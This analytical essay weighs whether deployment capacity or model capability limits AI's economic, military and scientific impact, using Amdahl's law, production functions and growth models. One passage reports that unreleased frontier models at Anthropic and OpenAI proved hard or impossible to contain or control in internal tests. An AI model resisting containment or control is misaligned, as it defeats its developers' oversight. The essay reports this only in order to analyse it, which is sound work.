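The more serious difficulty is that tools drift from low-stakes work into high-stakes work. Maven began as an image-recognition project. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that it identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts. That can still be useful if the tool only tells an analyst where to look next. But in February 2024 a Central Command official said that Maven had helped to identify targets for air strikes, which Airwars calls the first such public statement about individual strikes. Two years later it was helping to choose, rank and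 plan strikes on about 1,000 targets in a day. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports that by May 2026, parts of Palantir's platform could be automated so that a person approves a target and the software connects the remaining steps from sensor to weapon.

The use of an AI tool can drift without any new software, as when a commander starts acting on an office chatbot's summaries. Organisations can limit this drift by approving particular uses instead of whole tools. Approval for summarising documents would then not cover choosing targets, even with the same model, and a new review would begin when the output first feeds into an irreversible decision. This requires records of where people use AI, but according to Airwars, the US military says it has no way of knowing whether it used AI in specific strikes.

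Technical limits are harder to ignore than written ones. A chatbot with no connection to the target database cannot add a site to it, although a person can still enter the chatbot's answer by hand. But agents often need such connections to be useful, and reviewing each new one takes time. In a war, commanders will press for exceptions, and the official who has to refuse may be junior to them.

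## What it means for deployment to be the binding constraint

Slow approvals, missing test facilities and vacant posts all delay the use of AI. Some commentators draw the much broader conclusion that deployment has overtaken capability as the main limit on what AI achieves.

A binding constraint is the input that would raise output most if increased, with the others held fixed. Suppose a satellite operator has a strong model but only one engineer who can check its diagnoses. A second engineer would nearly double the number of diagnoses the operator can use, while a better model would add little. Once the operator has ten engineers, the model's mistakes may become the main limit. The binding constraint therefore depends on what an organisation already has, and it can change as the organisation improves.

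People often run three claims together:

- Deployment matters.
- Deployment is the largest limit now.
- Deployment will remain the largest limit as models improve.

Almost everyone accepts that deployment matters. GAO's audit of 13 AI purchases is good evidence for this, because officials described difficulties with contracts and data rights. But GAO did not ask whether a better model would have helped those offices more than fixing these difficulties, so its audit cannot show that deployment is the largest limit. The claim that deployment will be the largest limit in the future also needs evidence on whether organisations deploy AI faster when models improve.

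Economists usually compare equal percentage increases, but these can differ in cost and time. A vendor may supply a 10% better model at no extra charge, while training 10% more reviewers could take years. An organisation short of deployment capacity can therefore still get more for its money from a better model.

### Amdahl's law and a ten-year mission

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If a part takes up a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

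1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a space mission takes ten years: three for design, five for building and testing, and two for the flight. If agents make design ten times faster, design takes 0.3 years and the whole mission takes 7.3 years, which is only 1.37 times faster.

| Change | Length of mission | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Design ten times faster | 7.3 years | 1.37 times |
| Design takes no time at all | 7 years | 1.43 times |
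| Building and testing twice as fast | 7.5 years | 1.33 times |
| Design ten times faster, building and testing twice as fast | 4.8 years | 2.08 times |

Doubling the speed of building and testing helps almost as much as making design ten times faster. After the tenfold gain, design takes up only 4% of the schedule, so improving design tools further would save little time. The flight takes much longer than design, but its length depends on the planets' positions and the rocket's power, so the longest remaining stage is not always one that anybody can shorten.

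The formula assumes that each stage starts when the previous one ends and that a change in one stage doesn't affect the others. Real projects can break both assumptions. If agents also found enough design errors to cut building and testing from five years to four, the mission would take 6.3 years and the gain would rise to 1.59 times. Engineers could instead spend the full three years on design and compare ten times as many options. The mission would take as long as it would without agents but might return better science, which Amdahl's law does not count.

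### How far capability can replace deployment

Amdahl's law deals with time. To compare the value of two inputs, economists use a production function, which relates inputs to output. A simple one for AI takes output Y as the harmonic mean of capability C and deployment capacity D:

Y = 2 / (1/C + 1/D)

If capability (C) is 10 and deployment capacity (D) is 1, output is about 1.82. Raising deployment capacity by 10% increases output by about 9%, compared with about 0.8% for the same percentage increase in capability. Even infinite capability would increase output by only 10%, which the organisation could match with about 11% more deployment capacity.

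These results depend on how well one input can stand in for the other. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures this. It is the percentage by which buyers shift the ratio between two inputs when the relative price changes by 1%. At zero, the inputs are useless except in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. A high value means that buyers can easily replace one with the other. The harmonic mean is one case of a general formula:

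Y = (½C^((σ−1)/σ) + ½D^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

It has an elasticity of 1/2. Keeping capability at 10 and deployment at 1 but changing the elasticity gives very different answers:

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from 10% more deployment | Gain from 10% more capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (output equals the smaller input) | 10% | none |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 0.04% |
| 0.5 (harmonic mean) | 9% | 0.8% |
| 1 (geometric mean) | 4.9% | 4.9% |
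| Infinite (ordinary average) | 0.9% | 9.1% |

When the elasticity of substitution between capability and deployment is below 1, the scarcer input matters more. When it is above 1, the more abundant input matters more, because it can substitute for the scarcer one. An extreme example of such substitution would be an agent that installed itself and produced trustworthy evidence of its own safety. So people who agree that capability is far ahead of deployment can still disagree about which one to improve.

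The scores of 10 and 1 are invented, and no common scale exists for measuring both. The example only illustrates how deployment could be the binding constraint.

### Weak links in models of economic growth

In economics, a weak link is a necessary step that limits the output of the whole process. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 work. In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to AI. In their model, machines take over a growing share of tasks at a pace set by assumption. The remaining tasks can hold growth down, but growth can become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

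Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, extend that model and fit it to American data. They use an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. They first ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of total costs, output grows by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. Automating it infinitely well would raise GDP by about 2% if the elasticity of substitution is 1/2, and by less than 1% if it is 0.3. If all the work a person can do at a computer makes up a third of GDP, infinite productivity in that work would add about 18% at an elasticity of 0.3, 50% at 1/2 and 238% at 3/4. The same rule applies to the harmonic mean, where capability's share is 1/11, so infinite capability adds 10%.

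Jones and Tonetti then let automation spread over time. They estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If machines had kept doing only the same tasks after 1950, American businesses would have lost 87% of their later productivity growth. Automating more tasks had such a large effect because machines improve at least three percentage points a year faster than people do.

If AI continues this pattern, incomes in 2060 will be only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must keep doing some essential tasks. Infinite income is impossible, so by then the equations no longer describe a real economy. If 5% of tasks always need people and the elasticity of substitution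 between tasks is 0.3, automating the rest multiplies output by about 3.6. Growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve.

The paper is preliminary, and its history of automation comes partly from asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines took over in each period. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic". In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because he expects automation to come sooner than they assume. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks in production.

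Some models with bottlenecks do not have weak links in this strict sense. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into asking questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them. They warn that a bottleneck at any stage can lower output, but their formula multiplies the productivity of the four stages. A 10% improvement at any stage therefore raises output by 10% (an elasticity of 1), even if the other stages are much worse, so no stage binds more than another.

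The weak-link models only indirectly support the claim that deployment is the binding constraint. Jones and Tonetti assume that firms hand a task to machines as soon as that becomes cheaper, without waiting for a contract, a security review or a trained reviewer. Growth in their model is slow because machines are still too expensive or not good enough at some tasks, which is closer to a shortage of capability. Real delays in deployment would slow growth further. The model supports the claim only if checking and approving AI are themselves tasks that people must keep doing.

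### The argument of *AI as Normal Technology*

The fullest case for deployment as the main limit is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which they consider transformative. They describe four stages between a discovery and its effect on society, each with its own speed limit. In software, for example, researchers develop language models, companies turn them into coding agents, programmers learn to use the agents, and then firms and the whole industry reorganise around them.

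Their argument has roughly four premises:

1. AI brings benefits when people use it, not when developers train it.
2. People and organisations adapt slowly, over decades.
3. Better models do little to remove the obstacles to adapting.
4. Models can already do far more than organisations use them for.

If all four are true, deployment is the largest limit now and will stay so for a long time.

The claim that benefits come from use is the hardest to dispute, but some uses need very little deployment. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. This did not require rebuilding a factory or certifying an aircraft. Misuse may need little deployment too. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and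 Our Economic Future* that damage to a single weak link can cause large losses, so one criminal with a strong model might do great harm by hacking the financial system. Slow institutions can therefore limit the benefits of AI more than they limit its dangers.

### Fast adoption and slow adaptation

If organisations adapt over decades, the growth of some AI tools is surprising. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and GenAI.mil reached well over a million in less than half a year. In a related objection, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

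Narayanan and Kapoor replied to the claim of rapid adoption in September 2025, writing in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that "deployment is not diffusion." By deployment they mean making a product available, which is close to what the Pentagon means by access. They judge diffusion by how often people use a tool and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Most American doctors said in a survey that they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year before.

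Data on work hours support this. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, put generative AI's share of work hours at between 0.5% and 3.5%. All these figures predate the agents of 2026, and use has probably grown a lot since. But they show that a tool can attract a huge number of users while most work goes on as before.

Programmers have adopted agents especially quickly, which makes software a good test. In a July 2026 conference speech, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, integrating and maintaining it. If he is right, Amdahl's law implies that even instant coding would make the whole job only 1.5 times faster. But agents can already do some testing and maintenance, so the part they can speed up may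 be larger than a third.

The evidence for fast access is strong, but access is the easiest stage. The evidence that full adaptation takes decades comes mainly from older technologies, such as the roughly forty years that factories took to reorganise around electricity. Frontier agents are too new to establish whether adapting to them will take as long.

### Better models may speed up deployment

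Narayanan and Kapoor's third premise is the most important for the future. The best objection to it is that deployment depends partly on capability. A better model can do more of its own installation, makes fewer mistakes for reviewers to correct and may need simpler instructions. If so, developers raise deployment capacity whenever they improve their models.

Suppose again that output is the harmonic mean of capability and deployment, with capability at 10 and deployment at 1. If capability doubles and deployment stays the same, output rises by about 5%. If each 1% rise in capability also brings a 0.3% rise in deployment, doubling capability raises deployment by 23% and output by 28%. Because capability is growing so fast, even this weak connection makes better models worth much more. Deployment would still be the binding constraint in this example, but developers would loosen it by improving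 their models, without their customers doing anything.

Better models should help deployment most where the obstacles are messy data, missing software connections and poorly written procedures. They help less where a law requires an approval or a component has to spend months in a test chamber. Testers need as many trial runs to show a given level of reliability in a new model as in an old one. A more reliable model is more likely to pass, but each new version can make earlier test results out of date, so rapid progress can also add to the testing needed before deployment.

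Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the original essay, describes how deployment can also affect capability. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI progress as the product of repeated exchanges between research and real use. Developers may need to see agents fail in factories before they can build agents that work there. Slow deployment would then hold back capability, which makes it harder to say whether deployment or capability is the real limit.

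New companies are another way around slow organisations. A firm founded today has no old approval chain to redesign and can hire people who already work with agents. If it produces better goods at lower cost, it can take customers from older firms that never change. Economists who study only existing firms would then overestimate how long adaptation takes.

Entry is easiest in software. A new car-parts maker still has to buy machines and convince customers that its parts are safe. In space and defence, the main customer is often the same government agency that was already slow. New firms can avoid their competitors' habits more easily than they can avoid regulators and physical tests. SpaceX, for example, transformed the launch industry with far less bureaucracy than its older rivals, but it was founded in 2002 and first carried NASA astronauts in 2020, after a long process of tests and certification.

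Narayanan and Kapoor have become more open to one exception, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. In the September 2025 guide to their views, AI as Normal Technology, they said the field was "nowhere close" to it but conceded their thesis was more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved it. By July 2026, Narayanan considered it achievable in the laboratory and said their framework holds unless a discontinuity occurs. He still did not expect such a breakthrough to transform the economy quickly. In August, the two reported early evidence that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research, according to *At a glance*, the list they keep of their essays.

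Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still argue, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, that human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will. They are also founding a research organisation, STABL, to gather evidence on self-improvement, the spread of AI and the bottlenecks. This is sensible, because the evidence for their claim is so far much better for the present than for the next ten years.

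### Whether reliability counts as capability

Narayanan said in the July speech that AI's economic potential already exists and is "not gated by capability". But he also said that people who deploy AI name reliability as their main concern. When an agent fails unpredictably, the obstacle seems to be a lack of reliability that its developer ought to fix, rather than its users' slow habits.

His research group treats reliability as separate from capability and measures four aspects of it:

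- Consistency: the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
- Robustness: small changes in its surroundings do not make it fail.
- Calibration: it can tell whether it did the task correctly.
- Operational safety: people can recover from its failures.

A single accuracy score is not enough because it doesn't measure consistency. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, which an organisation could safely give it. Another with the same score might have a 30% chance of failing on any task, which makes it far less useful without a person to check its work. The group found that over about two years, accuracy rose sharply on its two benchmarks, while reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

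Measuring capability and reliability separately is useful, as Narayanan also argued in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an Asterisk debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, but it does not make reliability a deployment problem. Whether it is one depends in practice on who can fix it. If a developer can make an agent consistent through better training, as Narayanan hopes developers will, the organisation is waiting for a better product. If the agent is already consistent but the organisation lacks the trials to prove it, the organisation is short of deployment capacity.

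This weakens the fourth premise for mission-critical work. Even the best models' time horizons at 99% reliability are uncertain and probably only minutes long. For an agent that would command a satellite without review, capability in the broad sense may still be the binding constraint. The premise is much stronger for office work and for engineering tasks that people can check easily.

Both camps may agree on more of this than you would expect from their slogans. In November 2025, Kapoor and others looked for points that both sides accept in a joint statement with people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. The statement is titled *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025).

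### Computing power, electricity and withheld models

Even if an organisation has a capable model and is ready to use it, other shortages can stop it. For example, the Pentagon's chief AI officer was worried by a shortage of computing power. Retrying failed tasks makes that shortage worse, since seven attempts use about seven times as much computing power as one.

Whether a shortage of computing power counts as a deployment problem depends on its cause. A ministry that has not built enough secure servers is short of deployment capacity, but better management at the ministry cannot fix a global chip shortage. Electricity is another possible limit, since a data centre without a grid connection cannot run its chips. Agrawal and colleagues name computing power and energy as bottlenecks for developing AI, and developers' training runs compete with customers' use for the same machines.

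CSIS accepts that the United States needs more chips and energy but argues that adoption is now the neglected problem. It points out that building data centres has contributed a lot to recent American growth, while there is comparatively little evidence that industries are finding uses for AI fast enough to sustain the spending. Heavy investment in data centres is weak evidence of a surplus of computing power, however, because companies may be building for customers who are already waiting or for demand that will not arrive. China also appears to take adoption seriously, and in 2025 it set a national target of 90% AI adoption by 2030.

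A third possible limit is that developers keep their best models to themselves. Mills reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' debates told her that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies.

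The companies' replies partly support the report. OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. It also objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The report's sources are anonymous, and neither company has published enough for outsiders to judge how large the gap is. But the unreleased models' results in mathematics are strong evidence that it is considerable.

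For most organisations in this field, lack of access to withheld models is probably not the binding constraint today. A factory that has never connected a public model to its machines would gain little from permission to use a stronger one, while a mathematician who already uses the best public model every day might gain a great deal. If developers withhold models for years, more organisations will reach the limits of the public ones, and the restriction will matter to them too.

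The developers are withholding the models because they cannot yet provide safety assurance for them, and more factory engineers or faster contracts would not change that. Users face a similar problem, so better methods for controlling models might allow their release and make it easier for customers to approve them.

### Observations that could tell the constraints apart

Slow adoption is no help in choosing between these explanations, because all of them predict it. Each also makes some more specific predictions:

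| If this is the binding constraint | One would expect | This would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment capacity | Organisations with the same model get very different results, depending on their staff, data and test facilities | Well-prepared organisations get stuck on the same tasks as the others |
| Capability, including reliability | A new model raises finished work soon after it arrives, without new staff or procedures | Successive models leave finished work almost unchanged |
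| Computing power | Approved projects wait for servers, and prices or usage limits are high | Prices fall and servers stand idle, but use does not grow |
| Electricity | Chips that developers have already bought wait for power | Data centres have spare power but lack chips or customers |
| Withheld models | Developers' staff and selected partners do valuable work that good users of public models cannot match | A release brings little new work, even among experienced users |

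Several of these can be true at once in different places. Results can also mislead. A laboratory that gets more from a model than its neighbour may have better engineers for reasons unrelated to AI. A new model may seem to make little difference at first because people need time to learn what it can do.

An experiment would give clearer answers. Suppose a company has 40 similar maintenance teams and assigns them at random to four groups. One group gets a newer model, another gets extra engineers to test and connect the existing one, a third gets both, and the last gets neither. After six months, the company counts correct repairs and avoided breakdowns. If capability and deployment behaved like the harmonic mean with scores of 10 and 1, and each improvement doubled its input, the results would be:

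| Group | Output, with no change set at 100 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 100 |
| Better model | 105 |
| More deployment capacity | 183 |
| Both | 200 |

If capability were the scarce input instead, the two middle figures would swap places. The company would not need to measure capability and deployment on a common scale, because it would be comparing two things it could buy. It should also compare their costs, because the engineers might be much more expensive than the model. But six months would be too short to see the effect of a complete reorganisation, so the trial could miss some of the largest gains from deployment.

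Researchers would need to repeat such trials with each generation of models to learn whether deployment will remain the limit. They could also measure the time between a model's release and its first regular use on the same network. If better models make deployment easier, that time should fall even if the organisation doesn't add staff or change its rules.

The Pentagon could collect better evidence at little extra cost. The GenAI.mil task force cannot send its experts to every unit at once, so some units will have to wait. If it sent them to the ready units in random order and recorded finished work instead of logins, it could measure how much the experts add to the model, which all the units already have.

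## Whether deployment capacity limits scientific progress

Many people hope that AI's largest benefit will be faster scientific discovery. If deployment is the binding constraint there too, universities, hospitals and space agencies would gain more from learning to use today's models than from waiting for better ones. The argument has four premises:

1. AI multiplies ideas, designs and analyses.
2. Discovery also needs experiments, instruments, clinical trials or space missions.
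3. Slow organisations run those steps.
4. More deployment capacity would speed up those steps more than better models would.

The first three are true of much of science, but the fourth doesn't follow from them, because a step can be slow for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose a university team tests whether a drug slows ageing in mice, and the study takes 30 months:

| What takes the time | Months | What would shorten it |
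|---|---|---|
| Reading, planning and analysis | 6 | Better agents, or more use of existing ones |
| Reviews before an agent may use hospital data | 3 | Deployment capacity |
| Waiting for a grant, ethics approval and space in the animal house | 12 | Money, staff and simpler rules |
| Mice growing old | 9 | Only a different experiment |

Abolishing the data reviews would save three months. Agents that did the planning and analysis ten times faster would save 5.4 months, and halving the wait for money, approval and space would save six months. That wait would exist without AI, because it comes from a shortage of research capacity, meaning the money, people, equipment and permissions needed to do research at all. People who call science "bottlenecked by deployment" often count this shortage as a deployment problem, which makes the fourth premise look stronger than it is. The time the mice take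 to age is a physical limit, like cell growth or the flight time to Mars, and AI adoption can't remove it.

### Mathematics, where a proof is enough

Mathematics and theoretical computer science are counterexamples to the second premise, because their discoveries need no laboratory. By July 2026, Anthropic's model Fable had helped find a counterexample in three or more dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. In October, an AI from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a basic logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the problem's size. Anthropic posted its own refutation and said an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

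In November, the computer scientists Khanna, Putterman and Song posted a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that the main ideas came entirely from GPT-6.2 Astra, a model anyone can buy. Mathematicians needed better models to get these results but did not have to reorganise their departments, so the limit was model capability.

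People still have to check the results, and the effort varies a lot. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the Jacobian counterexample is extremely quick to verify. OpenAI's refutation came with a proof that the computer program Lean could check line by line. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement in Lean means the same as the original conjecture, but that is much less work than checking a long proof by hand. Khanna and colleagues described their part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying what the AI produced.

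Understanding the results may take longer than checking them. Many theorems assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and researchers now have to work out how much of them still holds. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in November that one AI-assisted paper on quantum proofs would have been a top result of 2025, but Aaronson had almost forgotten it days after it appeared. This shortage of absorptive capacity could become serious if AI keeps producing theorems faster than people can learn from them, though it limits the use of discoveries more than their number.

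### AI research, where the experiments run on computers

AI research needs experiments, but they run on computers that the developers control. The developers also built the agents, know their weaknesses and need nobody else's permission to use them. If deployment capacity were the only thing limiting science, AI research should be advancing very quickly.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Scores on Anthropic's capability index are rising 1.9 times as fast as they did in that period, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.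 METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which, taken literally, means that AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the earlier one.

These figures are uncertain. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it could help other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from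 increasing over the next year.

Anthropic had reported that its code output was up eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. METR's Thomas Kwa used this figure to estimate how much more productive Anthropic's researchers had become. If they used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only double the number of projects and the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore means that researchers now write more code for each unit of other work, and some of the extra code is probably worth less. Kwa's conclusion is a personal opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

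Agents have also become good at choosing experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The models only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them. The researchers compared each model with the best attempt at each problem by 24 human experts. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less computing time than the experts to reach the same score, though the confidence interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37). It did so at about a thirtieth of the cost.

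This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the quality of the final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The models are improving much faster at reaching a good answer quickly than at finding a better one. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems that give quick feedback and are easy to score, unlike much of science.

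Models do worse when they have to invent a method. Epoch AI asked agents to find a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper that the models had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that cost thousands of dollars. This is a comparison with only one paper, but the agents had the computers and the freedom to use them, so a lack of deployment capacity cannot explain the failure.

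### Laboratories that run themselves

A self-driving laboratory combines robots that carry out experiments with software that chooses the next experiment from the results. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions for an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks, cutting the cost of making a particular protein by 40% over six rounds. The result covers only one protein, and the experiment was unusually well suited to automation because the reactions used machinery extracted from cells, which avoided the wait for living cells to grow.

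Robots can also make samples faster than software can reliably interpret them. In 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported that the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials, partly because its software had misread X-ray measurements. Adding robots would have produced more samples without making their identification more reliable.

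Choosing experiments better can partly make up for a shortage of laboratories. GovCIO Media & Research's *What Battery Recycling Could Tell Us About AI's Role in Experimentation* describes agents at the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California that search the literature and propose ways to separate nickel and cobalt from used batteries. Finding the right chemicals and conditions can otherwise take thousands of experiments. Researchers choose which proposals to try, run the experiments and return the results to the agents. The project has not yet reported results. If an agent halved the number of experiments needed, the laboratory could answer twice as many questions with the same staff and equipment. A better agent might then help more than better deployment, contrary to the fourth premise.

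In biomedicine, most delays occur outside the model. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists grants that take 12 to 18 months from submission to award, mouse colonies that take many months to breed, and approvals for human subjects, animals and data. If reading and generating hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, making them 100 times faster saves less than 5% of the total. Blekhman's best example is Capable, a San Francisco start-up that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of its platform's six parts designs drugs. To save time, the company built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby.

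Most of Capable's gain therefore came from research capacity, though a 24-hour cycle would also be impossible if people took weeks to design each drug. Blekhman's 5% also leaves out the time an agent can save by preventing bad experiments. Because experiments often fail and have to be repeated, this can be far more than the time it saves on reading.

It is still unclear how well AI picks candidates. Robin, an AI system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, identified a possible treatment for dry macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Robin proposed an experiment with fresh retinal cells and fragments of light-sensing cells, but a reader of Blekhman's essay pointed out that the laboratory used a standard cell line and beads instead because they were easier to get. The reader suggested testing a few of Robin's lower-ranked candidates alongside the top-ranked ones, since the ranking adds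 nothing if both groups succeed equally often.

### Clinical trials and the "marginal returns to intelligence"

Medicines then have to go through trials in people. Insilico Medicine used AI to design rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung-scarring disease, and took about 18 months to get from a biological target to a candidate for testing. Xu and colleagues published the results of a mid-stage trial more than four years later, in June 2025. Patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. The trial had only 71 patients, so the drug still needed larger trials.

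Each patient took the drug for 12 weeks, about a twentieth of those four years. Safety tests and an earlier trial took some of the rest, but recruitment, approvals and paperwork can be much faster than usual. Britain's RECOVERY trial enrolled its first COVID-19 patient on 19 March 2020. By 16 June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Many hospitals enrolled patients during ordinary care, using a simple protocol. Few trials could match this speed, because the drug was old and well understood and the pandemic made patients quick to find. The trial succeeded because of research capacity, without frontier AI.

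Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects experiments, missing data and human rules to slow AI down at first, but expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* considers the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more a field would achieve with more intelligence if everything else stayed the same. Amodei predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10.

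One such way is to design better drugs, because many trials are large only because the drug works slightly. For a typical trial comparing two groups, the number of patients needed in each is roughly

n = 16/d²

where d is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, while a strong one with d = 0.8 needs only 25.

Safety, however, is just as hard to prove for a drug that works well. To be 95% confident that a side effect kills fewer than one patient in 1,000, doctors need to treat about 3,000 patients without such a death. If the side effect takes five years to appear, they must also wait that long, which is at least half of the five to ten years in Amodei's prediction. His prediction is more plausible for diseases where doctors can see quickly whether a drug works, and for discoveries that stop short of a treatment.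 Agrawal and colleagues also advise discounting such forecasts from the heads of AI companies, who may be biased and may attract investors by sounding optimistic.

### What limits space science

Space missions run into several limits, and AI helps with only some of them:

| Limit | Example | What would loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Perseverance's rock samples remain on Mars because fetching them became too expensive | A larger budget or a cheaper design |
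| Flight time | New Horizons took nine and a half years to reach Pluto | Faster rockets |
| Data links | The same spacecraft needed about 15 months to send back its Pluto data | Larger antennas, or software that picks what to send first |
| Instruments | In one recent round, astronomers requested about nine times the available hours on the James Webb telescope | More telescopes |
| Operations staff | People plan most of a rover's activities | Agents and on-board planners |
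| Analysis | The Rubin Observatory in Chile can issue millions of alerts in a night | More use of AI |

Deployment helps most with the last two. Perseverance's on-board planner has already raised the mission's productivity by more than 10%, and engineers expect AI to halve the time they spend planning the rover's routes. These gains are small beside the cost of a new mission. Agents could even lengthen the queue for the Webb telescope by helping astronomers write more proposals.

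Analysis is different because the data already exist. In 2017, Christopher Shallue of Google and the astronomer Andrew Vanderburg found an eighth planet around the star Kepler-90 by using a neural network to search data that the Kepler telescope had collected by 2013. NASA is also using AI to help scientists get through decades of lunar data more quickly, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *NASA turns to AI to speed lunar research and future moon missions* (2026). The agency's trouble with scattered and restricted data matters most for this kind of work. An agent could search an archive this month if NASA gave it access, whereas a new spacecraft would take years to build and fly even if its design were perfect.

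Planetary science still depends on new missions in the long run, because archives contain only what old instruments were built to detect, and the discoveries in them eventually run out.

### The Genesis Mission after one year

The United States is testing whether government can speed up science by providing AI, computers and data together. In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to lead the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade. NASA joined in July 2026 (Taveau, 2026, *NASA Joins Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI-Driven Discovery*).

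The mission's first-year record consists mostly of inputs. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 297 research projects at 369 institutions, $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from partners, and a new supercomputer called Lux. One call for proposals drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, so researchers are keen to take part. The fact sheet describes what the projects will do. GridFM 2.0, for example, is meant to simulate up to a billion grid situations in 24 hours. The department only completed the first group of projects in October, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026), so a lack of discoveries by November is unsurprising. But Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told FedScoop early in the year that it would show "quite a lot of results this year".

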